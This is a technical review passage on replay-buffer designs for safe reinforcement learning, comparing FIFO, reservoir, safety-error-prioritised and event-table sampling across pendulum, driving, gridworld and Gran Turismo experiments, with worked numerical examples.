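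With a first-in-first-out buffer, the pendulum agent forgot in the way Lipton and colleagues describe. After 100 episodes it could swing the pendulum up in either direction. By episode 390 it had lost the direction it no longer used, because the buffer contained little except swings in the other direction. The preferred direction then changed several times, and by episode 507 the agent could no longer balance the pendulum at all. Storing every transition largely prevented this, and reservoir sampling worked equally well with a buffer of only 10,000 transitions. Reservoir sampling replaces stored transitions at random so that every transition so far is equally likely to be in the buffer.

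The magnet task had the opposite result. A small buffer of recent transitions beat every other method, and small networks trained on recent data did better than much larger ones trained on all the data. De Bruin and colleagues attribute this to the magnets' forces, which vary so sharply with position that the networks must be very accurate along the ball's actual path. Old data from elsewhere use up capacity the networks need for that accuracy. But when the controller acted 200 times a second instead of 50, keeping only recent transitions went from the best method to the worst.

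A safety critic, like the pendulum agent, needs data from states that the current policy avoids. The policy may need local precision, as in the magnet task. Separate networks can train on separate data, so the four-legged robot's policy trains on fresh experience while its critic continues to train on old failures. Reservoir sampling could limit the size of the unsafe buffer, but each period of training would still be represented in proportion to the number of failures it produced. If nine tenths of all falls happened early in training, about nine tenths of the buffer would come from that period.

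De Bruin and colleagues also tested retention by TD error, which overwrites the transitions that the critic predicts well. If the predictions later get worse, the transitions that could correct them are gone. With noise in the sensors and motors, error-based selection favoured noisy data. When both retention and sampling depended on the error, the noise in the recorded position was 17% larger than when retention was based on exploration and sampling was uniform.

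Tests of importance weights by De Bruin and colleagues support correcting a critic's output instead of its loss. On the noisy pendulum task, weights that undid the effects of both retention and sampling made a reservoir buffer perform much worse, because they cancelled its broad coverage of states. The researchers would correct only distortions in the distribution of outcomes that follow an action, and leave useful state coverage alone. A buffer that sorts states by outcome changes both the outcome distribution and the state coverage. These experiments all measured control performance, and none counted violations.

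### Replaying successes instead

*Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions* (Lam and Chhabra, 2025) takes the opposite approach to keeping failures. It trains a simulated space robot arm with seven joints to touch a capture point on a piece of debris without hitting the rest of the debris. One pair of critics evaluates how well the arm approaches the point, and another pair evaluates collision avoidance.

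At regular intervals, the agent ranks its latest episodes by success and total reward and copies the better half into a priority buffer. The share of each training batch drawn from this buffer stays at its maximum while fewer than 40% of episodes succeed, then falls linearly to zero at a success rate of 80%. For example, if the maximum were half the batch and 20% of episodes succeeded, 40% of the episodes in the priority buffer would be successes. Successful episodes would then make up about 30% of the training data instead of 20%, assuming episodes of equal length.

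This makes sense early in training, when failures are plentiful and the arm rarely reaches its goal. Both designs replay more of whichever experience is scarce. For the collision critics, however, the rule reduces the share of collisions in the data. Where collisions depend on chance, this makes the critics underestimate the risk, just as replaying extra dangerous experience makes the two-buffer critic overestimate it. Failures become scarce above a success rate of 80%, but sampling is uniform by then and no separate buffer preserves them.

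Lam and Chhabra report that training with the obstacle converged after 200 to 300 episodes in four runs. They suggest that the separate critics and the priority buffer made training fast, but they did not run the task without the buffer. They report success rates but do not count collisions separately.

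## Priorities computed from safety errors

With separate buffers, someone has to decide what share of each batch should come from dangerous experience. Prioritised replay sets the share automatically, but its usual priority is the error in predicting reward, which can be small even when a step was dangerous. Two methods published in 2025 instead compute the priority from the error of a safety estimate, either alone or combined with the reward error.

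### MaxSafe: the safest policies first, then the best of them

*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaxSafe, a framework in which the agent first minimises the probability of becoming unsafe, then picks the policy with the highest return among those that achieve this minimum.

This differs from subtracting a penalty for each violation or setting a limit on risk. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist:

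| Action | Chance of a later collision | Return before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 2% | 10 |
| Follow | 0.1% | 8 |
| Brake hard | 0.1% | 6 |

With a penalty of 100 per collision, overtaking the cyclist is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and following is worth 7.9, so the agent overtakes. It also overtakes if it only has to keep the risk below 5%. Under the MaxSafe objective, it rules out overtaking and follows.

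The strict order can make the agent give up a lot of return for a very small reduction in risk. If the car could also stop at the roadside, with a risk of 0.09% and a return of 0, it would have to stop, giving up a return of 8 to avoid one collision in 10,000 such decisions. Small errors in the estimated risk can therefore change the agent's behaviour completely, so accuracy about rare failures matters more than it would under a penalty.

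### The reachability estimate and the action mask

To compare actions by risk, the agent needs an estimate of whether an unsafe state is reachable. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already used a learned reachability function to separate states where the agent can stay safe from states where it can only limit the violations. Fan and colleagues learn reachability for each state-action pair. In its simplest form, such an estimate G(s, a) is the probability that a violation follows if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

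G(s, a) = E[1 if the step is a violation, otherwise min G(s′, a′)]

The minimum runs over the next actions a′. The reachability TD error is the gap between the quantity in brackets and the current estimate.

Safety critics usually evaluate the next action the agent's own policy would choose, so their estimates depend on how skilful that policy is. The minimum removes this dependence. If the car skidded under an early policy and then crashed only because of bad steering, the skid itself doesn't get a high G.

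The action mask is the set of actions the agent may still choose. In the example, it contains following and braking hard, which share the lowest G. An agent that always chooses from this set keeps its overall risk at the minimum. Q-learning can then handle the second level of the objective by taking its maximum over only the permitted actions. Fan and colleagues prove that their procedure for learning the optimal masks converges.

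An exact mask is awkward with a neural network because tiny differences between its risk estimates can rule out good actions. If the network outputs 0.00100 for following and 0.00099 for braking hard, the mask allows only braking hard, and the agent loses 2 units of return over a meaningless difference. Safety polarisation softens the mask by giving unsafe state-action pairs low Q-values instead of deleting them. For instance, one could subtract from each action's Q-value 1,000 times the difference between its risk and the lowest available risk. Overtaking would drop from 10 to about −9, while following would lose only 0.01 and remain the best choice.

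### What a reachability error gives priority to

Both the mask and the polarised Q-values depend on G, and G learns from violations, which are rare. Fan and colleagues therefore sample transitions according to their reachability TD error. A surprisingly fast lap or an unexpected bonus does not affect this priority, and a routine step that the network correctly rates as safe gets almost no priority.

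The minimum in the target also affects which transitions have large errors. Suppose a car 10 metres from a wall is moving too fast to avoid it, whether it brakes, swerves left or swerves right. At 30 metres it could still have stopped, but it accelerated. If the table of G values starts at zero, one crash while braking raises G for braking at 10 metres to 1. The minimum at 10 metres stays at 0 because both swerves are still rated as safe. The decision to accelerate therefore has no error and gets no extra priority.

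The minimum rises to 1 only after the car has crashed with all three actions. Accelerating at 30 metres then has an error of 1, the largest possible. This is the failure-adjacent transition, where a high priority is most useful, but the agent computes the new error only when it next replays the transition. A network may need fewer than three crashes if it generalises from one manoeuvre to another.

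Chance outcomes bias the estimates here too, but the bias does less damage. With a priority exponent of 0.6, a squared-error loss and no importance weights to correct the sampling, a table-based learner would estimate the 2% risk of overtaking at 8.1% and the 0.1% risk of following at 1.3%. Both estimates are far too high, but they keep the risks in the same order, and the mask doesn't change because it uses only that order.

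Over several steps the order can change. A route with two hazards of 0.9% each has a total risk of 1.8%, so it is safer than a route with a single hazard of 2%. Under the same assumptions, the learner would estimate 9.8% for the route with two hazards and 8.1% for the route with one, and would mask the safer route. An agent that ranks routes by G therefore still needs importance weights, or a sampler that leaves the mix of outcomes unchanged.

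Fan and colleagues report near-maximal safety and an optimal trade-off between reward and safety on driving and control tasks. In the abstract, they give no violation rates or returns, and they credit the result to the method as a whole. Polarisation and the new priorities both act on unsafe actions, so a lower violation rate than older algorithms would not show how much the sampling contributed. Measuring its contribution would require a comparison that keeps the polarised Q-function and changes only the sampling rule.

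### An urban driving agent with a cost for predicted harm

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) compare their agent, EthicAR, with and without its sampling rule. They published the paper in August 2025 and revised it in November as *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. EthicAR chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a planning time of up to two seconds, and a conventional controller turns these into steering and acceleration.

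The agent receives a reward for driving well and a separate cost for putting people at risk. To compute the cost, the system predicts where nearby vehicles will go. For pedestrians and cyclists it uses their recorded future paths with random noise added, which is possible only in a simulator. It then checks whether the car's outline overlaps anyone's predicted outline at any moment of the planned path. If there is no overlap, the collision probability is zero. Otherwise the system computes

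P = 1 − F(D²) = e^(−D²/2)

where D is the distance between the two road users, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty, and F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. P is 61% at D = 1, 14% at D = 2 and 1% at D = 3.

The risk to each person is P times an estimate of harm between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the highest risk along the planned path. Harm grows with the person's change of speed in the collision, which is greater for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 94% of the difference between their speeds.

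The cost combines three principles, each with a weight of 3.33:

cost = 3.33 × (average risk + average difference in risk + (highest harm)^γ)

The average covers everyone involved. The difference discourages the agent from protecting some people at the expense of others. The last term depends on how bad the worst collision would be, however unlikely it is. Its exponent γ is at least 1 and is separate from the discount factor.

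Suppose the planned path overlaps a cyclist's at D = 2, with a harm of 0.6 for the cyclist and 0.02 for the car's occupants. The risks are 0.081 and 0.003, so their average is 0.042 and their difference 0.078. With γ = 1, the cost is 3.33 × (0.042 + 0.078 + 0.6), or about 2.4, of which harm contributes 2.0. If the two outlines had missed each other by a few centimetres, both risks would have been zero. The cost would also have been zero if the harm term counts only predicted collisions.

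This explains why Li and Okhrin saw costs close to zero at most training steps, with occasional high spikes. Predicted paths seldom overlap, and when they do, the harm term makes the cost jump. Because the cost rises when a crash is merely predicted, it gives an earlier warning than a collision count. But it misses close passes where the predicted paths don't overlap, though many drivers would call those near misses too.

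The agent learns with a version of soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, that keeps the expected total cost D(π) below a limit η. It maximises

J(π) − λ (D(π) − η)

where J(π) is the expected return and the multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit. A higher λ makes the policy pay more attention to the cost critic. This doesn't help if uniform replay has taught the critic to output nearly zero for every action, since the policy then has no reason to prefer one action over another on safety grounds.

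### Ranking a near miss, a crash and a routine step

Li and Okhrin's priority adds the two TD errors:

p = ω_r |δ_r| + ω_c |δ_c|

Here δ_r is the reward error and δ_c the cost error. The weights depend on the ratio of the errors, ρ = δ_r/δ_c, limited to between 0.2 and 5:

ω_r = ρ/(1 + ρ), ω_c = 1/(1 + ρ)

The larger error therefore gets more weight, up to 5/6, and the smaller one gets at least 1/6. If the ratio uses the absolute values of the errors and stays within its limits, the priority simplifies to (δ_r² + δ_c²) / (|δ_r| + |δ_c|). With or without the limits, the priority is between 83% and 100% of the larger error, so the rule is close to using the larger error alone.

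The next table applies it to four invented transitions, with a priority exponent of 0.6. The reward errors are plausible for this agent, which gets 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. In the near miss, the car kept its speed and hit nothing, so the reward was about as expected.

| Transition | Reward error | Cost error | Combined priority |
|---|---|---|---|
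| Routine step | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Near miss | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.05 |
| Crash into a vehicle | 10 | 5 | 8.33 |
| Unexpected arrival | 15 | 0.01 | 12.5 |

These priorities lead to the following number of draws for every draw of the routine step:

| Transition | Reward error only | Cost error only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.7 | 27 | 2.6 |
| Crash into a vehicle | 6.0 | 42 | 6.0 |
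| Unexpected arrival | 7.7 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

Priorities based only on reward errors lead to the near miss being sampled less often than the routine step. Combining reward and cost errors corrects this, although the near miss is still sampled far less often than the arrival. The combination does not increase how often the crash is sampled, because its reward error was already large. Priorities based only on cost errors strongly favour both dangerous transitions, but the arrival, which is needed to train the reward critic, is then rarely sampled. Li and Okhrin chose the combination to balance driving performance against the ethical cost.

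The result depends on the scale of the costs. If the designer divided all costs by ten, the near miss would have a cost error of 0.24 and a combined priority of 0.27, below that of the routine step. The weights of 3.33 in the cost therefore also control how often the agent replays dangerous experience. Reachability errors avoid this particular problem because they always lie between −1 and 1.

A crash usually brings less reward and more cost than predicted, so its two errors have opposite signs. Taken literally, the published formula then gives a negative ratio, so the lower limit of 0.2 applies and the crash gets a priority of 5.83 instead of 8.33. Li and Okhrin write that the weights depend on the errors' relative magnitudes, so they probably meant the ratio of absolute values.

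### Results with and without the sampling rule

Li and Okhrin trained their agents in the MetaDrive simulator on 1,300 traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from six US cities. They trained each agent for 1.5 million steps with several random seeds, but do not report the number of seeds. They tested the agents on 75 scenarios held out from training.

The baselines each lacked one component. One used ordinary replay instead of prioritised replay, and another had no LSTM, the part of the network that remembers earlier observations. A third had no cost limit and received the cost as a deduction from the reward. A standard agent trained on the reward alone. The table gives the average risk to other road users, on the scale of probability times harm, for agents trained to protect everyone:

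| Agent | Cost limit 0.6 | Cost limit 0.75 | Cost limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Without LSTM | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Cost deducted from reward (no limit) | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Standard, reward only (no limit) | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

At the strictest limit, 0.6, prioritised replay cut the risk to others by 57% compared with ordinary replay, from 0.165 to 0.071. It cut the risk by 37% at a limit of 0.75 and by 26% at 1.0. Most of the total reduction relative to the standard agent was achieved with ordinary replay, and switching to prioritised replay accounted for 29% of it at 0.6, 16% at 0.75 and 12% at 1.0.

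These shares depend on the order in which one adds the components. At all three limits, the agent with prioritised replay but no LSTM put others at more risk than the agent with an LSTM and ordinary replay. Frequent replay of dangerous steps seems to have helped mainly when the network also had information about how the traffic had been moving.

The results vary widely. At a limit of 0.6, the standard deviations are 0.074 with prioritised replay and 0.135 without it. If these describe variation across the 75 scenarios, the difference between the averages is about five times its standard error at a limit of 0.6 and about twice its standard error at a limit of 1.0. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs, which could be considerable.

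Li and Okhrin also trained "selfish" agents, whose cost counted only the risk to the car itself. Prioritised replay did not consistently reduce that risk. It lowered the risk from 0.044 to 0.041 at a limit of 0.6 and from 0.052 to 0.025 at 1.0, but raised it from 0.038 to 0.044 at 0.75. For agents trained to protect everyone, prioritised replay lowered the car's own risk at all three limits.

Li and Okhrin report that all the agents reached similar rewards in training with a cost limit of 1.0, but only EthicAR kept its cost within the limit. The extra safety therefore does not seem to have reduced driving performance much, although they report the rewards as curves, not as test results.

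The main measure is the predicted risk that the agents trained on, and the paper gives no collision rate for the 75 scenarios. Four scenarios that Li and Okhrin selected for closer study provide some more direct evidence of how the agents' behaviour differs, though not of how often. In one, another vehicle turned right into the car's path. The standard agent and the agent without prioritised replay both crashed into it, while EthicAR gave way despite having priority. When following a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, EthicAR stayed behind and the baselines tried to overtake.

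The experiment is also a modest test of robustness, because the test scenarios were new. However, they came from the same dataset as the training scenarios, so the results do not show how the agent would cope with different roads, weather or driving habits.

The comparison removes prioritised replay entirely, and no agent used priorities based on the reward error alone, so it cannot separate the effect of adding the cost error from the effect of prioritising. The invented transitions suggest that near misses would benefit most from the cost term, and a comparison with a reward-only variant would test this.

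### Does the emphasis fade once the danger is learned?

A cost error, like a reward error, shrinks as the critic learns to predict the transition, so the rule emphasises dangerous transitions only while the agent is still learning about them. How soon the emphasis fades depends on the errors of the other transitions. In the next table, the near miss from the example becomes more predictable while the other errors stay the same. The figures again show how many times it is drawn for each draw of the routine step. The last column uses the cost itself as the priority, with 0.1 added so that zero-cost steps can still be drawn.

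| Cost error of the near miss | Cost error only | Combined | Cost itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 27 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 6.9 |

With cost-only priorities, the near miss still has a higher priority than routine steps after its cost error has fallen by 96%, because their cost errors are even smaller. With combined priorities, it no longer does by then, because the routine step's reward error exceeds both errors of the near miss. The near miss also loses priority faster because the weight on its cost error falls from 5/6 to 1/4 as the error shrinks. MaxSafe's priority does not include reward errors, so its emphasis should last longer, as in the cost-only column.

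As with ordinary prioritised replay, the fading of emphasis does harm only if later training makes the critic's predictions wrong again. Where outcomes depend on chance, as in the wet-road example, the errors never disappear, so the emphasis does not fade completely. An error-based rule therefore eventually stops emphasising the dangers that are easiest to predict but keeps replaying the random ones.

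Basing the priority on the level of risk avoids this fading. *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (2025) does this for a driving agent by converting the estimated risk of a traffic situation into a sampling probability. The complete system reduced collisions by up to 92% compared with conventional reinforcement learning algorithms, but it also included a separate safety model, so this figure does not measure the effect of the sampling alone.

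A risk-based priority stays high even after the agent has learned all it can from a transition. This makes overfitting more likely when the buffer holds few dangerous situations. But if the risk estimate uses only what was known before the outcome, the critic trains on near misses and crashes in their true proportion, as under Keijzer's rule.

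## Event tables: fixed shares of each batch for chosen events

Reserving a fixed share of each batch for chosen events keeps the agent replaying them even after it predicts them well, when priorities based on prediction errors would fade. In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022), the designer names the events that matter, such as passing another car or leaving the track. The agent stores the steps that led up to each event in a separate table and fills a fixed share of every batch from it.

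### Filling and sampling the tables

An event has two parts: a condition ω, which is true or false for any state, and a history length τ. The buffer contains one table per event and a default table that receives every step. Training works as follows:

1. The agent acts and stores the transition in the default table and in a temporary record of the episode.
2. If the new state meets an event's condition, the agent copies the last τ transitions of the episode into that event's table, except those already there.
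3. To build a batch, it draws a fixed share from each table, for example 50% from the default table and 10% from each of five event tables.
4. It trains on the batch with any off-policy algorithm.

Each table has its own capacity and deletes its oldest entries first. The agent doesn't sample from an event table until the table holds a minimum number of transitions, which reduces the risk of overfitting to the first few events. The tables use little extra memory because they contain only references to the stored transitions.

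The sampler draws single steps from a table rather than whole sequences, so the steps in a batch are not strongly correlated. It can draw them uniformly or by TD error. Kompella and colleagues use TD error in many of their experiments.

### Why the history matters more than the event

In the earlier example, 200 crashes were spread over a million transitions and each batch held 256 draws. Suppose an event table supplies 10% of each batch. The table below shows the average time needed to carry a crash's penalty back through the last ten transitions, again for a tabular learner that sets each entry directly to its target.

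| Contents of the event table | Updates between draws of a given crash | Updates between draws of a given earlier step | Updates to carry the penalty back ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event table | 3,900 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| Crash only | 8 | 4,300 | 39,000 |
| Last 10 steps | 77 | 77 | 770 |
| Last 50 steps | 360 | 360 | 3,600 |

If the table stores only the crash, the agent learns the crash's value about 500 times sooner. But the penalty still spreads back one step at a time, as the default table supplies each earlier step, so it takes just as long to reach the decisions that could have prevented the crash. Storing the last ten steps makes the penalty spread back 50 times faster. A history of 50 steps reaches further back, but each step is sampled less often because more steps share the same 10% of the batch.

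Kompella and colleagues tested histories on a gridworld obstacle course. The agent had to get past spikes and lava, then find keys and open doors on the way to a goal. It lost 1 point for touching spikes or lava, and lava also ended the episode. Six events, including touching a spike, picking up a key and reaching the goal, each had a history of 50 steps. Over 30 runs, this setup did better than using the goal as the only event, with any history length tried, including 1. According to the paper, events along the way work better because a long history before a distant goal contains many poor actions early in training.

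This test changes both the number of events and the history length, and it doesn't include six events with a history of 1. The researchers made a cleaner comparison on simulated robots, where they kept the same events and varied only the history length. Sufficiently long histories improved the results there too.

### Correcting the mix of outcomes

Event tables select transitions by outcome, so they also bias the mix of outcomes. Kompella and colleagues derive weights to offset this bias. If η is the event tables' total share of the batch, a transition outside the tables gets the weight 1/(1 − η). A transition inside them gets 1 − ηP, where P is the probability that the same action in the same state produces a transition outside the tables.

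These weights are far too weak for rare crashes. In the wet-road example, filling a tenth of each batch with 200 crashes raised the learned risk from 1% to 85%. Weighting the crash by 0.90 and the safe pass by 1.11 only lowers the estimate to 82%. The formula doesn't include the number of transitions in the event table, and each crash comes up so often because that number is small. The ordinary importance weight, 1/(N q(i)), accounts for it.

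The experiments do not test the correction. Deterministic tasks don't need one, and in mildly random tasks Kompella and colleagues relied on longer histories, which bring a larger number of ordinary outcomes into the event tables. Longer histories help less when a crash ends the episode, because a safe pass enters the crash table only if a crash follows within τ steps.

### The speed-up theorem and why crashes fall outside it

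Kompella and colleagues prove a speed-up for table-based Q-learning with a fixed data-collecting policy. Let N be the number of samples that a known bound requires for a given accuracy. Then

N(event tables) ≤ (1 − η)^(2m) × N(uniform)

where m is a whole number that measures how strongly the tables over-sample their contents. For a given m, the history must satisfy

τ ≤ (1 − η)^m / ((m + 1) n μ)

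where n is the number of event tables and μ limits how common an event may be in the collected data. With two event tables, η = 0.5 and τ = 200, the theorem allows m = 1 if each event state makes up at most one in 1,600 collected steps. The required number of samples then falls to a quarter. If each event makes up at most one in 4,800 steps, m can be 2 and the number falls to a sixteenth.

The factor of 2 in the exponent comes from the known bound, which is proportional to L/c³, where L and c are the sampling probabilities of the most and least frequently drawn state-action pairs. Multiplying both by (1 − η)^(−m) multiplies the bound by (1 − η)^(2m). However, the proof shows only that the sampler draws each pair at least this much more often. If L grows by a larger factor than c, the speed-up is smaller than stated.

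The theorem also requires that the optimal policy either visit an event state much more often than the data-collecting policy does or end its episodes there. A goal that the agent rarely reaches early in training meets this condition, but a crash does not, because a good policy crashes less often than an exploring one.

A crash table would still over-sample its contents, because that part of the proof requires only that events be rare in the data. But the speed-up applies only to states from which the tables are likely to contain the whole optimal path, and the steps leading to a crash are not an optimal path. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a crash table to help an agent learn to avoid crashes sooner.

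Kompella and colleagues recommend using penalised states as events only in a case the theory does not cover, when a neural network replaces the table of values. The purpose there is also different, because these events may keep the agent from forgetting what can happen nearby.

### Faster learning in grids, simulated robots and a race

Most of the experiments measure how quickly and reliably agents learn. The simplest used a three-room gridworld. Half of each batch came from the default table, 20% from the table for an event at the gaps between rooms, and 30% from the table for an event at the goal. Over 30 runs, agents learned faster with event tables than with uniform sampling, and their results varied less between runs. Prioritised replay was also faster than uniform sampling, but its results varied much more. Using TD errors to choose transitions within each event table worked best.

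In a similar grid with two rooms, Kompella and colleagues deliberately tested poorly chosen events, reserving 30% of each batch for the events in each test. An event at the goal made learning much faster, with or without another at the gap. An event near the goal helped less, but still more than the best extra reward the researchers could design for reaching the gap. An event only at the gap, or near the start, did no better than uniform sampling, because information about the reward still had to spread from the goal back to the gap through samples from the default table.

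Learning was worse when bad events took up more than 30% of the batch than when they took up 30%. With good events, the exact share hardly mattered. Kompella and colleagues therefore suggest limiting event tables to about 30% of the batch in total unless the designer has chosen the events carefully.

In tests on four simulated MuJoCo robots, the events were moments of high reward. For Half-Cheetah, a running robot, the events were rewards above 8, 12 and 16, and their tables supplied 20%, 10% and 10% of each batch. Agents with event tables needed roughly half as many training epochs as those with uniform sampling. Prioritised replay at best matched uniform sampling, and a higher exponent made it worse. Event tables are thus useful for more than rare failures, but this experiment replayed successes more often and measured only reward.

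The researchers also used the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. On a 1,700-metre stretch of track, the agent had to use an opponent's slipstream, the region of reduced air resistance behind a car, to gain speed and overtake. The two events were a strong slipstream, with a history of 10 seconds, and finishing ahead, with a history of 15 seconds. Each event's table supplied 10% of the batch.

All five runs with event tables won consistently by epoch 110. With uniform sampling, the five runs started winning anywhere between epoch 70 and epoch 505. Late in training, the average winning margin was 18.4 metres with event tables and 14.4 metres without. Setting the slipstream threshold so low that almost any following distance counted, or so high that few did, reduced the advantage, but the results were still no worse than with uniform sampling.

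### Starting the obstacle course from a different cell

Kompella and colleagues tested whether agents could cope with a starting position they had not trained on. On the obstacle course, training episodes always began at (1, 1). Every 20 epochs, the researchers tested the agents from (1, 4) and counted how many of the 30 runs reached the goal.

Agents with uniform or prioritised replay learned early to finish from the new start but lost this ability as training continued, while agents with event tables kept it. The researchers suggest that the first two groups settled on a path from (1, 1) that avoids the nearby spikes. Their buffers then filled with experience from that path, and the networks lost their estimates for the cells around it. The spike table supplied 10% of every batch, however the policy changed.

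This kind of forgetting is easy to miss because an agent that always starts in the same corner can keep its score while its value estimates a few cells away get worse. Lipton and colleagues saw forgetting lead to new failures in ordinary operation, whereas here it appeared only when the starting position changed.

This is evidence of robustness to only one new start, three cells away. The test counted completed courses, not contacts with spikes or lava. All six event tables were in use, so the improvement may not come from the spike table. Removing only the spike and lava tables, which together supplied 16% of the batch, would show how much the dangerous experience contributed.

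### Remembering to stay on the track

The second Gran Turismo experiment counted violations directly. The agent drove a Porsche 911 alone on the Lago Maggiore circuit, where a lap takes about 1,200 steps, and received a penalty for leaving the track. With uniform sampling, the agent repeatedly stayed on the track for several epochs, then began to cut corners again once its data contained few examples of leaving the track.

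Kompella and colleagues added a single event, which occurred when the car had been back on the track for two seconds after leaving it. The history of seven seconds was meant to include the departure as well as the return. This event received only 1% of the buffer and 1% of each batch, or about ten of 1,024 transitions. They tested the current policy over three laps every five epochs. These are the results for epochs 1,000 to 2,000:

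| | Event table | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that left the track, average | 11.1% | 25.3% |
| Policies that left the track, best run | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Policies that left the track, worst run | 18.0% | 30.5% |
| Average best lap of policies without penalties | 114.61 s | 114.46 s |

The event table more than halved the share of policies that left the track, but laps took 0.15 seconds longer. Its worst run was better than the best run with uniform sampling. If each method had five runs, as in the researchers' repeat of the experiment, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. In the repeat, the car had to be back on the track for only one second and the history was five seconds long, and 86.9% of policies stayed on the track, close to the 88.9% in the first experiment.

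The improvement could come from drawing excursions more often or from keeping them longer. Twenty PlayStations with 20 cars each produced about 4,000 transitions per second, so the default table, with a capacity of nearly ten million, covered only the last 41 minutes of driving. The event table had room for about 1,400 excursions of 70 steps each. How far back it reached depended on how often cars left the track:

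| Excursions during training | Share of all steps in their histories | Increase in draws due to the event table | Period covered by the event table |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 laps | 0.58% | 2.7 times | 1.2 hours |
| One in 100 laps | 0.058% | 18 times | 12 hours |
| One in 1,000 laps | 0.0058% | 170 times | 5 days |

As excursions become rarer, each one stays in the event table longer and the sampler draws it more often relative to ordinary driving. The paper doesn't report how often cars left the track during training, so the separate contributions of retention and sampling are unknown. A comparison run could separate the two effects by keeping the table the same size but sampling excursions only in proportion to their natural share of the experience.

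The event also leaves out some dangerous driving. A car that never gets back on the track doesn't trigger it. The seven-second history includes two seconds after the return, so it misses the moment of departure if the car spends more than five seconds off the track.

The agent violated the limits less often, but it was trained and tested with the same car on the same circuit. The result doesn't show whether it would cope with a wet surface or an unfamiliar bend.

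### Sorting experience by scenario or style

Gran Turismo agents used several tables before event tables existed. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained GT Sophy, an agent that beat leading human players. They faced what they call the exposure problem, which is that some situations arise only if opponents happen to create them. A chance to overtake from the slipstream on a long straight may come up a few times in a race or not at all.

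The Gran Turismo researchers worked with a retired competitive player to identify the critical situations on each track, then launched cars directly into varied versions of them. Experience from each scenario went into an assigned table, and fixed weights set each table's share of the batch. The supplement to *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* lists eight to ten tables with a total capacity of ten million transitions. Sony AI's *How to train your race car* explains that choosing scenarios at random made the mix of data fluctuate, so the agent could temporarily lose a skill. The fixed shares made its performance far more consistent.

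Wurman and colleagues measured the effect in races between two teams of four cars. The full system had a team score of 19.7. The score was 18.6 without the slipstream scenarios and 16.7 when the agent also used a single table. Even in the best configuration, the agent's ability to pass from the slipstream still fluctuated during training, which the researchers attribute to changes in the buffer's contents.

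A multi-table buffer sorts experience by how the episode began, while an event table sorts it by what happened later. If a car leaves the track once in 100 laps of solo driving, that failure is just as rare in a table for solo driving as it was in the original buffer.

*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Sony, used both designs to train agents whose playing style a user can change during a game. The Gran Turismo 7 agent used multi-tables. The agent for Horizon Forbidden West, in which the player fights machines, used event tables sorted by style, which stored the steps before events such as damage caused with the requested weapon.

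Capobianco and colleagues report that stratified sampling was important in Gran Turismo but that the event tables played a negligible role in Horizon, possibly because the styles were not rare. Training activated each of the 18 styles in about 5% of episodes, and the agent also retrained on each transition as if the user had requested other styles. An event table adds little if the ordinary data already contain enough of each event.

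### Finding rare transitions without naming them

Event tables cover only events that someone has thought to define, so an unexpected failure has no table. This is a serious limitation for safety. Kompella and colleagues suggest that users who don't know a task well start with an event at the goal or with thresholds on the reward. A designer could similarly define a failure event with a threshold on cost or low reward, which would cover unforeseen accidents as long as they were penalized. The researchers leave open how to discover useful events automatically. In their theory, choosing a perfect set of events would require knowing which states the optimal policy visits.

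Saxena and Scheinker instead look for transitions that are unusual compared with the rest of the buffer. They standardise each feature, such as a position or joint angle, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A transition's statistical leverage measures its distance from the centre of the data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction.

In its basic form, the method uses only the feature with the highest excess kurtosis, a measure that is large when a few values lie very far out. The score ℓ(i) is then the squared standardised value of that feature. The sampler draws transition i with probability

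p(i) = (1 − β)/N + β ℓ(i)/Σ ℓ(k)

so a share β of the draws follows the score and the rest is uniform. A second version, called tail-flat, uses the score only to find the top tenth of transitions and draws uniformly from those.

The scores don't use rewards, outcomes or value estimates, so the agent can train more often on an unusual state without replaying its bad outcomes disproportionately often, as under Keijzer's rule. The scores also don't fall when the agent learns to predict a transition.

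In the gridworld with the rare annex, the method found the rare region without labels:

| Sampling rule | Reached the goal from the rare region | Error of Q in the main room |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88.2% | 0.31 |
| Prioritised by TD error | 88.8% | 0.26 |
| Leverage, β = 0.5 | 94.1% | 0.36 |
| Tail-flat, β = 0.5 | 97.8% | 0.57 |
| Tail-flat, β = 0.75 | 98.9% | 0.87 |
| Half from each region, using labels | 98.7% | 0.72 |

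The strongest version did as well as sampling with labels, but its error in the main room was nearly three times that of uniform sampling. The annex was also easy to find because it lay at large values of a single coordinate and made up 5% of the data.

Failures are usually much rarer. A group that makes up a fraction ε of the buffer and lies z standard deviations from the rest adds about εz⁴ to a feature's kurtosis. For 200 violations in a million transitions, the increase is only 0.125 at z = 5, so another feature with slightly heavier tails could easily hide them. At z = 10 the increase is 2, which is much easier to detect.

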